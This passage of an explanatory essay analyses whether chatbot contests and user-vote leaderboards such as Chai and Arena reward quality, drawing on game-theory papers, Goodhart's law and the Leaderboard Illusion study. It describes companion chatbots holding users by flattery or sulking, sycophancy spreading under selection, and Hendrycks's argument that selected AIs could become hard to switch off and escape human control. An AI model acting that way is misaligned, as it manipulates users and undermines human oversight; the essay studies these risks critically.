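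Rewording a prompt mostly produces random differences that tend to cancel out, but commercial bias may not cancel out. The researchers repeated the test with six different starting points, including a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst, and got similar results. They also computed the equilibria of some small versions of the game, with at most six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second provider usually helped her a lot.

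The theorem requires more of the user, who must know how well each model would serve her and draw the right conclusions from what that model tells her. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and want future work not to rely on such implausible abilities.

### From one user to many

The theorem covers a single user, but a contest produces one ranking for a whole population. One of the Latent Space hosts asked Beauchamp about this, since people who come for role-play, therapy or sexual content may want different things. He replied that people's tastes are surprisingly similar and differ mostly in degree. For example, one person finds a joke hilarious and another finds it slightly funny. He guessed that Spotify would keep over 85% of its users if it offered only its top five musicians. He gave no data to support this, and added that AI doesn't yet produce content as varied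 as YouTube's. If he is right, one typical user can represent the rest.

If he is wrong, a shared model can serve everyone badly. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the game to many users with different aims. They compare a personalised market, where providers can treat each user differently, with an anonymous one, where providers must offer everyone the same model. The anonymous case includes models that anyone can download, which would cover those that contest entrants publish on Hugging Face.

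One version of their example has two users, Ann and Ben, who each want to know which of 20 answers is correct. A right answer is worth 1 to them, a wrong answer 0, and no answer 0.1. A blind guess is worth 0.05 on average, so a user who knows nothing won't answer. Providers A and B both know the answer. Provider A earns 1/4 if Ann gets it right and 3/4 if Ben doesn't answer. Provider B earns 1/4 if Ben gets it right and 3/4 if Ann doesn't answer.

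In an anonymous market, a provider that reveals the answer reveals it to both users and earns 1/4, while a provider that withholds it earns 3/4. Both providers can therefore end up withholding it, which leaves Ann and Ben with 0.1 each when each could have had 1. In a personalised market, Provider A can earn an extra 1/4 by telling only Ann, and Provider B can do the same with Ben. Both users then learn the answer, and each provider earns 1/4, less than if both had withheld it. Collina and colleagues compare this to firms that can charge each customer a different price and lose their profits to competition.

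In a personalised market, every user provably does nearly as well as she would with a provider who shared her aims and knew what the competing providers all know, if two conditions hold. Each provider's utility must split into separate parts for separate users, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern her. An anonymous market needs a stronger condition: some providers must want what is good for users, and every user must matter to at least one of those providers. Even then, a single newcomer with unusual preferences can spoil the result for everyone else, which doesn't happen in a personalised market.

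The researchers checked both conditions on American opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The fitting error was 30 to 40% larger for the stronger condition. Some groups were harder to match than others. Among ideological groups, for example, the very conservative group was consistently the hardest. These tests measured how well opinions overlap and didn't involve models competing for users.

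A contest whose winner becomes the default for everyone looks more like the anonymous market. Chai's plan to choose a suitable model for each conversation would have brought it closer to the personalised market, but Beauchamp found that random blending gave most of the benefit. A shared model can still adapt to what a user tells it. In one proof for anonymous markets, the provider uses the first message to find out what kind of user it is talking to.

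### Whether the theorem covers a contest

Neither paper discusses contests in which developers compete for a score, so applying the results to Chai is an inference from the papers' assumptions, which fit Chai poorly. The theorem depends on providers being biased in different directions, but a contest rewards every developer for the same thing. If developers care only about the score, they all have the same utility function, so the convex hull of their utility functions is a single point.

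In a hypothetical contest ranked by chat length, a user at midnight can either keep chatting or go to bed. Some nights the conversation is good for her, and other nights she needs the sleep. Her utility is 1 if she makes the right choice and 0 if she doesn't. Every developer's utility is 1 if she keeps chatting and 0 if she stops, regardless of the night. The mismatch with her utility is at least 0.5 however the developers are weighted, and adding more developers with the same aim wouldn't reduce it. Twice that mismatch covers the full range of her utility, so the theorem guarantees her nothing.

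The drug companies would have the same problem with a patient who needed no drug. Their biases towards their own products cancel out, but both still favour prescribing something, because neither earns anything when the doctor prescribes nothing. Similarly, in a contest ranked by chat length, no developer benefits when a user stops chatting and goes to bed.

The best reply is that developers differ in their tastes and their reasons for entering. Beauchamp's observation that payment didn't change how often they submitted suggests that money isn't the main reason. Someone who loves detective stories will build a different companion from someone who loves slapstick, so users probably get a wider choice of styles. But variety only satisfies the theorem if the developers' biases cancel, and a bias they all share can't cancel. Developers who don't care about money can still share a bias, because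 a hobbyist who enjoys watching the score rise has the same aim as someone who wants the prize. If one developer puts 90% of the weight on chat length and 10% on the user's interests, and another puts 70% and 30%, every weighted average of the two still puts at least 70% on chat length.

A single developer who cared only about users' interests would satisfy the condition, since all the weight could go on that developer. In the theorem, the user would find and choose that developer. A contest instead selects models by their ranking, and if it ranked them by chat length, a model that encouraged people to log off and sleep would place near the bottom.

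The developers' incentives also differ from those in the theorem, where providers gain from what the user goes on to do. Collina and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on AI systems that compete to be picked as the winner, which is what contest entrants do. That could work very well for users. If people could tell which model was best for them, even developers who cared only about winning would have to build it, and the convex hull wouldn't matter. But the theorem doesn't support the argument when people can't tell, because it assumes that they can.

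The case for user choice rests on how well people can judge what a model does for them. They are probably good judges of whether a joke is funny or a character is consistent, because they can see everything they need when they vote. They are less able to judge a plausible falsehood or a habit that takes months to form.

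## The case that competing on user metrics rewards harmful behaviour

A chatbot can raise its score in ways its users don't notice, and the main argument against these contests starts there. It has five premises:

1. The metric is only a proxy for what is good for users.
2. Some ways of raising the metric don't help users. A companion can hold someone's attention by being funny, but also by flattering them or acting hurt when they say goodnight.
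3. Many developers enter, and they try many different things.
4. The platform promotes whatever scores well, without asking why it scored well.
5. A developer who refuses to use a harmful technique loses exposure to developers who use it.

If all five hold, harmful techniques will tend to spread among the leading models, even if nobody intends any harm. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes two versions of a companion on different collections of romance dialogue. One collection happens to contain more characters who sulk when their partner leaves, and users chat for longer with the version trained on it. The hobbyist sees only that this version scores 40 points higher, so he publishes it on Hugging Face, where other entrants build on it.

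Defenders of the contests can accept much of this. The main disagreement is over how much a harmful technique can raise a score, compared with a real improvement, before users notice and leave.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

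*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the top scorer tends to be less good than its score suggests, as happens when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, the correlation holds over the normal range but fails outside it. Ten more minutes of chat may indicate a good conversation, but five more hours probably don't.

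In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal rise together only because something else raises both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are often long, so a reward model may learn to prefer length, and selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate manipulation of the measure, as when a developer gets friends to vote for his model.

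### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how large the regressional effect could be. Suppose 100 developers each enter one model, and each model's score is the sum of its quality (whatever benefits users) and its hook (whatever else raises the score). Quality and hook vary independently, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.

The variances of independent traits add, so the standard deviation of the score is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner leads the average entry by 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5 units. Quality and hook vary equally, so each accounts for half the lead, about 1.8 units.

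If hook has twice the standard deviation of quality, the standard deviation of the score is √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, and the lead grows to 5.6 units. Each trait's share of the lead equals its share of the variance, so hook now accounts for four-fifths of the lead.

| Spread of hook, compared with quality | Winner's average lead | Part due to quality | Part due to hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
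| Half as large | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Twice as large | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The winner in every row has better than average quality, so if hooks are harmless, ranking by a flawed metric is still better than picking a model at random. But if a unit of hook does as much harm as a unit of quality does good, the winner is no better for users than an average entry in the equal case, and 3.4 units worse in the last row. In the last row, a unit of hook cancels the winner's advantage even if it does only a quarter as much harm as a unit of quality does good.

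The example also shows how far abstaining can lower a good model's ranking. A model whose quality is two units above average is better than about 98% of its rivals. If the developer keeps the model's hook one unit below average, the model scores 1, and in the equal case about 24 of its 99 rivals will score higher. Beauchamp said Chai could disregard the bottom 80% of entries, which would include a model in 25th place.

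### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is any correlation between quality and hook. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when the goal and the error in the measure depend on each other. For normal distributions and strong selection,

quality's share of the lead = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of hook and c is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. They state the result for cases where a is larger than b, but the fraction is an ordinary regression slope and holds for any two variables that are jointly normal.

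When quality and hook vary equally, quality's share is half, whatever the correlation between them. When hook varies twice as much as quality, a correlation of +0.5 raises quality's share from 20% to 29%, and one of −0.5 cuts it to zero. At −0.8 the share is negative, and the winner's quality is on average 1.1 units below that of a typical entry. Picking an entry at random would then be better than holding the contest, even if the hook itself did no harm.

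Skilled developers may be good at both flattery and accuracy, which would make the correlation between the two positive. But it could also be negative, because working on flattery leaves a developer less time for accuracy, and flattery is often inaccurate.

The bell curve is also an assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that with normally distributed errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers shrinks only very slowly as selection gets stricter. When the error has a heavy tail, meaning that a few entries have extreme errors, choosing more strictly by the measure can make the goal worse past a certain point. Their rough guide for such cases is that if measure and goal correlate at 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% may be counterproductive. By the same formula, keeping only the top 20% would require a correlation of about 0.98.

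For companion chatbots, a heavy tail would mean that most tricks do little and a rare one works extremely well. Chai has published nothing that shows whether its entries follow this pattern.

### When creators compete for a recommender's favour

The example treats quality and hook as luck, but developers choose how much effort to put into each. Computer scientists and economists have modelled similar choices by people who compete to have a platform recommend their videos, music and posts.

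*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) examines when producers specialise and when they all make the same kind of thing. It starts from the ideal case, in which the recommender has perfect information about what each user values and shows each one the best match, calculated with a dot product like the one in Chai's proposed controller. There are no hooks, so producers can win only by making something people value.

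Whether producers specialise depends on how varied users' tastes are and how fast costs rise with product size, but not on the number of producers, so opening a contest to more developers needn't give users more variety. If two users have entirely different tastes, a product must be √2 times as large to please both as well as a specialised product pleases one. The larger product costs (√2)^β times as much, where β sets how fast costs rise. If β is 2, that is exactly twice as much. Above 2 it is more than twice as much, and producers start to specialise. Specialised producers can earn a profit because each faces fewer direct rivals, whereas without specialisation competition drives profits to zero.

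*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) includes the hooks in its model and calls them gaming tricks. Quality and gaming both raise engagement, but gaming takes less effort. Quality makes content more valuable to the user, while gaming makes it less valuable. Users won't consume content whose value to them is below zero, and the platform shows each user the most engaging item they are willing to consume.

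In a simple version, a chatbot made with no effort is worth 1 to the user. Each unit of quality adds 1, each unit of gaming subtracts 1, and engagement is the sum of quality and gaming. Winning the user is worth 1 to the developer, quality costs 1 per unit, and gaming is free. A developer who provides 0.5 units of quality can add 1.5 units of gaming before the user leaves, for an engagement of 2. A rival can beat that with 0.8 units of quality and 1.8 of gaming, but both chatbots are worth zero to the user.

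Quality and gaming rise together here because a developer needs quality to make up for the gaming. Users therefore can't assume that a well-written, top-ranked companion is free of manipulation. If the platform instead chose at random among acceptable chatbots, developers would have no reason to put effort into either quality or gaming, and the user would get the effortless version, worth 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users are alike and effortless content has some value, ranking by engagement always leaves users worse off than random choice. The second condition probably fits chatbots better than videos, since a base model is already useful before anyone fine-tunes it.

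In the model, trying to fix a contest by making manipulation harder can lower quality. Suppose gaming costs 0.5 per unit instead of nothing. A developer will spend at most 1, the value of winning. That buys one-third of a unit of quality and four-thirds of a unit of gaming, compared with a full unit of quality when gaming was free. Developers still have to game to win, so they have less left to spend on quality.

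Results are less bleak when users differ. With two kinds of user whose tolerance for gaming is fairly similar, ranking by engagement can be better for them than random choice, presumably because a chatbot that limits gaming enough to keep the less tolerant group gives the more tolerant group a net benefit. With many kinds of user, a platform can get less engagement by ranking on engagement than by ranking on quality, because developers each aim at a small group and invest little in quality, and many users won't tolerate enough gaming to make up for the engagement lost to low quality.

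Immorlica and colleagues tested for a link between quality and gaming with a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users described posts from their feeds. They treated angry posts as gamed and the number of "favorites" as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but small, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak evidence of a link, because favorites are a user metric and anger may attract them.

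The model's most important assumption for chatbots is that users can tell when something is no longer worth their time. This is the only reason developers in the model provide any quality. If users stayed regardless, the easiest way to win would be to game the metrics and provide no quality.

*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) finds that competition between platforms doesn't reliably protect users when the platforms learn from user data. A platform with many users has an advantage over its rivals even if it doesn't fully cater to what users want. This weakens Beauchamp's argument that competition protects users because they can switch when bored. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) studies platforms that each adopt a model to maximise their market share, and finds that adding more models or platforms doesn't necessarily improve users' welfare or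 the variety on offer.

An invented example shows how adding a model can leave users worse off. Two apps serve a population in which 45% want romance, 45% want comedy and 10% want a mild mixture. A romance model is worth 10 to romance fans and nothing to anyone else, and a comedy model is worth 10 to comedy fans and nothing to anyone else. One app can offer each, which gives the average user 9. A developer then releases a bland model that is worth 10 to the people who want a mixture and 1 to everyone else. An app that offers the bland model against a romance app attracts the comedy fans and the mixture group, 55% of the market, and it would get the same share against a comedy app. Both apps therefore adopt the bland model, and the average user gets 1.9.

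### Natural selection and its critics

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a much broader version of the selection argument. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. A contest like Chai's clearly does, since entries differ, developers build new models from old ones, and high scorers attract users and imitators.

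Hendrycks expects both useful AIs and AIs that only appear useful to spread. People who try to reward an AI for telling the truth end up rewarding it for saying what they believe is true, which encourages sycophancy. An AI is also harder to switch off if its owner relies on it for their wellbeing. None of this requires malice. Even if some developers build unselfish AIs, Hendrycks thinks others will build selfish ones that outcompete them. He concludes that humans could eventually lose control of their future, though critics of companion apps don't need to make such a large claim.

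The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion without a formal model, which is a fair complaint. Cowen argued that AIs will evolve to please us, at least for a while, because people will copy and recommend the ones that please them. He added that people could also use incentive contracts to control AIs, as they do with employees. But in a contest that ranks by votes, evolving to please us is what the critics fear, because flattery pleases people too.

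Selection can produce a bad trait without anyone choosing it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) charged AI agents for the length of their output but not for mistakes. The agents' accuracy on arithmetic fell from 37% to 10%, even though the researchers never told them the payment rule.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the most developed objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, where they argue that AI systems are more like domesticated animals than wild ones because people decide which systems to copy. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient rather than selfish. Competition can also make products safer. Airlines publish their safety records because passengers care about crashes. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and its costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

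This is a strong reply to the claim that markets inevitably breed power-hungry AI, but it is a weak defence of ranking by engagement. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe" and that some breeders have wanted vicious dogs. Boudry repeats in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In a contest, the platform acts as the breeder and may be selecting for longer chats. The airline comparison also depends on visible harm. A plane crash makes the news and investigators find the cause, whereas a user who gradually stops seeing friends may never connect that with an app.

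Even a well-meaning breeder of AI systems could go wrong. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who study evolution and AI, point out in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI systems can test only outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also see a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easy it is to control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders have selected for traits that don't affect human control, whereas selecting AI for greater cognitive ability may weaken that control. The point about testing also applies to small companion models, though they are very different from the systems these researchers have in mind, because votes and chat length don't show why users respond as they do.

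### What outside developers change

Most of this argument applies to any company that depends on engagement. A firm that builds its own chatbots can also test many versions, as Chai's own team does, and keep whichever holds users longest. If it removes a behaviour that holds users, it may lose them to a rival app.

Opening the contest to outsiders adds entrants, but a wider range of hooks would do more damage than the extra numbers alone. In the worked example with equal spreads, the winner's average hook is 1.1 units with 10 entrants, 1.8 with 100 and 2.3 with 1,000, and its quality rises by the same amount. Outsiders may widen the range because they don't share managers who can forbid a technique, and they may try things that no employee would propose. If the hooks have a heavy tail, each new entrant also adds another chance of finding an extreme one.

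Outside developers usually have less reputation to lose than established companies. If a model causes harm, a developer known only by a username can abandon that name and start again. The platform's brand suffers instead, which gives the platform a reason to police the developers, though it didn't build their models and may not know what went into them.

Outside developers also see less of the harm. The feedback that Chai's early entrants could download might reveal a cruel reply, but it wouldn't show that the user had been chatting until three in the morning every night for a month. The platform has the records to find that out, and so does a firm that builds its own chatbots.

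A hobbyist developer who dislikes manipulation can accept a lower rank more easily than a company can accept lower revenue. But the next model on the leaderboard then moves up a place, and if that model is manipulative, users are still manipulated. Only the platform can remove the advantage of manipulation for every entrant at once, because it sets the ranking rule.

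## Whether user votes measure quality: evidence from chatbot leaderboards

Defenders and critics of these contests disagree first about whether a high score means a better model. Chai has published too little to settle the question. Arena has released records of nearly two million votes, and outside researchers have studied what developers did once a high Arena rank became valuable.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

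An Arena visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both answers as bad. Visitors can also keep chatting until they prefer one model, but most don't. In the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed in 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns. The researchers discarded conversations that mentioned a model or AI company by name, because those could reveal which model was which.

The site doesn't show every pair of models equally often, so the Bradley–Terry calculation reweights the votes. If visitors see one pair four times as often as another, each vote on the more common pair counts a quarter as much. Arena now publishes a range beside each model's rank, from the best to the worst position the margins of error allow. A model in third place with a range of one to six may be no better than the model in sixth.

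The early evidence that Arena's votes matched expert judgments came only from comparisons between a strong model and a weaker one. Developers also had less reason to tune their models for Arena in 2023 than they do now.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of how developers compete on Arena. It combines records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

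Researchers found that some developers were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once under code names. A developer could then release one version, and the scores of the others never appeared on Arena's leaderboard. To estimate how common this was, the researchers collected random comparisons from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from university laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate Arena leaderboard for models that read images. These counts are estimates because models sometimes misidentify their makers. Meta's count was probably higher than usual because the company was about to release Llama 4.

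As with Chai's entries, luck inflates the best of many scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 20 identical versions, and each score has a standard error of 5 Elo points, roughly what 5,000 votes would give. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so

expected inflation = 1.87 × 5 ≈ 9 points

With 3 versions, the inflation would be about 4 points. A nine-point lead means winning only 51.3% of votes, but scores at the top of the leaderboard are close. In an April 2025 table reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, the second-placed model had 1,407 points and GPT-4.5 had 1,398, so nine more points would have tied them.

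Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena, then called LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena pointed out in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that the margins of error overlap. With margins of about 21 points either way, two identical models would land about 12 points apart on average. The researchers' point is that a developer who could choose which copy to publish would have gained four places by luck.

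The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. A gap that large is less likely to be due to chance, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

Luck explains less of the winner's lead when the versions really differ in their appeal to voters. Suppose the true appeal of the 20 versions to Arena's voters has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 5. The winner's expected lead over the average version is then 1.87 × √(20² + 5²), or about 39 points. Only about 2 of those points come from luck, and the other 36 or so would remain however many times the versions were retested.

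Whether those 36 points are a distortion depends on what the leaderboard is for. LMArena argued that any sizeable gain from private testing must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Singh and colleagues worry that the developer has instead found the version that best suits Arena's visitors, whose preferences may differ from other users'. More votes can't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree that the voters prefer the winner.

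The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average score of 1,200. They report in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These figures are inconsistent, since testing more versions should produce a larger gain. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to what luck alone would produce, so it is reasonable for versions that are equally good, but it omits the gain from versions that really do appeal more to voters.

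### Who gets the data

Developers also get data by taking part in Arena. A company that serves its own model receives every question visitors send to that model. If a third party hosts the model, its developer may have to rely on public data or ask for a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

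The reweighting is meant to stop unequal sampling from biasing the scores, but it can't equalise what developers learn from the questions they receive. Past questions are useful to developers because visitors repeat some of them. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. Arena's founders had argued that visitors' fresh questions would prevent developers from training on the test. The repetition weakens that argument, though most of the questions were new.

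To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of training but different shares of Arena conversations. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

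| Share of Arena conversations in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is the 112% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. That equals a gain of about 205 points on the Elo scale. The exam score fell slightly, and the researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena.

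LMArena replied, correctly, that the experiment involved no human votes and so didn't show that anyone could gain that much on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human voters, but a correlation found among existing models may not hold for a model trained on Arena's own conversations.

The exam is also a weak test of whether the model got worse in other ways. A model could become much more helpful with everyday questions without learning more facts. The experiment shows that Arena's data helps a model answer the kind of questions people ask on Arena. To find out whether the model had learned to be helpful or only to please Arena's visitors, someone would have to test it with other people asking their own questions.

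### Models that stop competing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models had dropped out, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. That difference is modest. The larger problem is that a model that has dropped out keeps a score based on old questions, while the questions users ask change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%.

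The researchers simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind of task but only 20% on the second. The mix of tasks shifted from the first kind to the second over 2,000 comparisons. When the researchers removed model D halfway through, models A and D ranked too low, and B and C too high. Model D missed the later comparisons, which included more of the second kind of task, where it did better. Because Bradley–Terry calculates all the scores together, this affected the other models' scores too.

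### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena first responded on X that it published only the score of the model a developer released, a policy it had designed to prevent developers from reporting only their highest test score. Willison found this response disappointing. A developer that tests dozens of versions can release whichever one scored highest.

In its longer reply, LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that since January 2025 it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple versions, which suggests that the earlier policy hadn't made this clear.

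LMArena also said that the researchers had undercounted open models, which by its own figures made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not 8.8%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues gave a figure of 8.9% for fully open-source models alone, and adding their 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. LMArena defended unequal sampling by saying that it showed the best models more often to make the site better for visitors.

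The rules have since changed. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published that May, if more than ten versions had been tested at once, the released model's score would be "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, drops the threshold of ten and marks the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

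New votes reduce score inflation caused by luck. If Arena adds them to the old votes, a nine-point inflation based on 5,000 votes would shrink to between six and seven points after 2,000 more. If Arena counted only the new votes, the inflation would disappear immediately. Under either method, an advantage gained by choosing the version that best suits Arena's visitors would remain.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's current policy |
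|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Not adopted: developers receive the results for unreleased models privately and can withdraw them |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the site's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such quota |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
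| List every model removed | Adopted |

Arena accepted the easiest recommendation and declined the one the researchers considered most urgent. It has also become less specific about what data it will share. In May 2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but its current policy mentions releasing "a fraction" of what it collects. Researchers have separately shown that dishonest voters can manipulate such rankings, and Arena screens for suspicious activity.

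### The Llama 4 episode

Arena's current rules also require a developer who wants a score listed before full release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. In April 2025, the tested and released versions of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick were not identical. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the model rose to second place on the leaderboard, and that users were confused because it didn't seem to match the one they could get.

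LMArena explained the difference in a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April. The version on the leaderboard was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and said it would tighten its policies.

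A few weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. He had a reason to play down the leaderboard, since his product was doing badly on it. Still, Meta had a version that voters rated highly and chose to release a different one, which is hard to explain if votes are a good measure of overall quality.

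### Length, formatting and accuracy

The tuned version's answers give some idea of what had won the votes. According to Surge AI, which sells human evaluation of AI models and so competes with Arena, the model responded to a question about the time with a long answer full of bullet points, bold text and emojis that never addressed the question.

Arena's researchers had been worried about style before this. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the academic group that ran the site, introduced "style control", which estimates how models would rank if their answers were equally long and had similar formatting. The ordinary calculation explains each vote by the difference in strength between two models. Style control adds four more possible explanations. In simplified form,

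log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in headers) + b₃ × (difference in bold text) + b₄ × (difference in lists)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The calculation finds the strengths and the four b values that best fit all the votes. It can separate the strengths from the b values because the same model's answers vary in length.

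Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that, the remaining 0.16 is due to strength. A would then win about 54% of votes between answers of the same length, and its lead would shrink from 70 Elo points to 27.

On difficult questions, style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and raised Llama 3.1 405B to third. In Willison's April 2025 table, style control moves Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from joint second to joint fourth, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stays first and two OpenAI models stay joint second. Style therefore affected the order of closely ranked models but didn't account for the top models' lead.

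Style control can correct too much or too little. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and the adjustment can then take away credit the model deserved. It also corrects only for the features it measures, so a model that won votes by praising every question in two short, unformatted sentences would keep its whole advantage. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* because newer models seemed more expressive than older ones.

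Factual errors are harder to correct for, because someone has to check the answers. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected from coin tosses if none of the votes were ties. In one case, the winning answer had made up a line of Dorothy's dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*.

Arena's voters agreed much more often with the Berkeley students, 73 to 83% of the time, but the students judged only pairs in which one model was clearly stronger. When models are close, voters have fewer differences to judge by, and expert judges also disagree with one another more. Surge AI benefits commercially from a poor result, so its figure is better evidence that voters miss errors than of how often they miss them. Together, the two checks suggest that votes separate good models from bad ones fairly well but are much less reliable for ranking the leaders.

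### Arena in late 2026

Arena is now a large business. It became a company in April 2025, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). That September it began selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories, as LMArena's *New Product* (2025) announced. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, when its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

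Arena therefore wants to sell to the laboratories it ranks. This gives the company a reason to avoid rules that its largest customers dislike, such as a requirement to publish the scores of their failed versions. That isn't evidence that paying improves a model's rank, and Arena's evaluations would lose their value if people stopped trusting them.

Arena has also added measures other than votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that in July 2026 it began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as preference, which suggests that votes did not already capture accuracy. It has since added an index of deceptive and unauthorised behaviour. Another addition, "AutoEvals", still depends on votes. It ranks models with reward models trained on millions of past votes, so it will inherit those voters' preferences and add the reward models' own mistakes. The site has also expanded from single answers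 to AI agents that carry out tasks such as writing code or researching a topic. Arena says visitors gave these agents about 160,000 tasks in one recent week.

### How far this applies to companion apps

Luck inflates the best score on Chai, as it does on Arena. Chai can correct for this in the same way, by scoring the winner again on new votes before it awards a prize.

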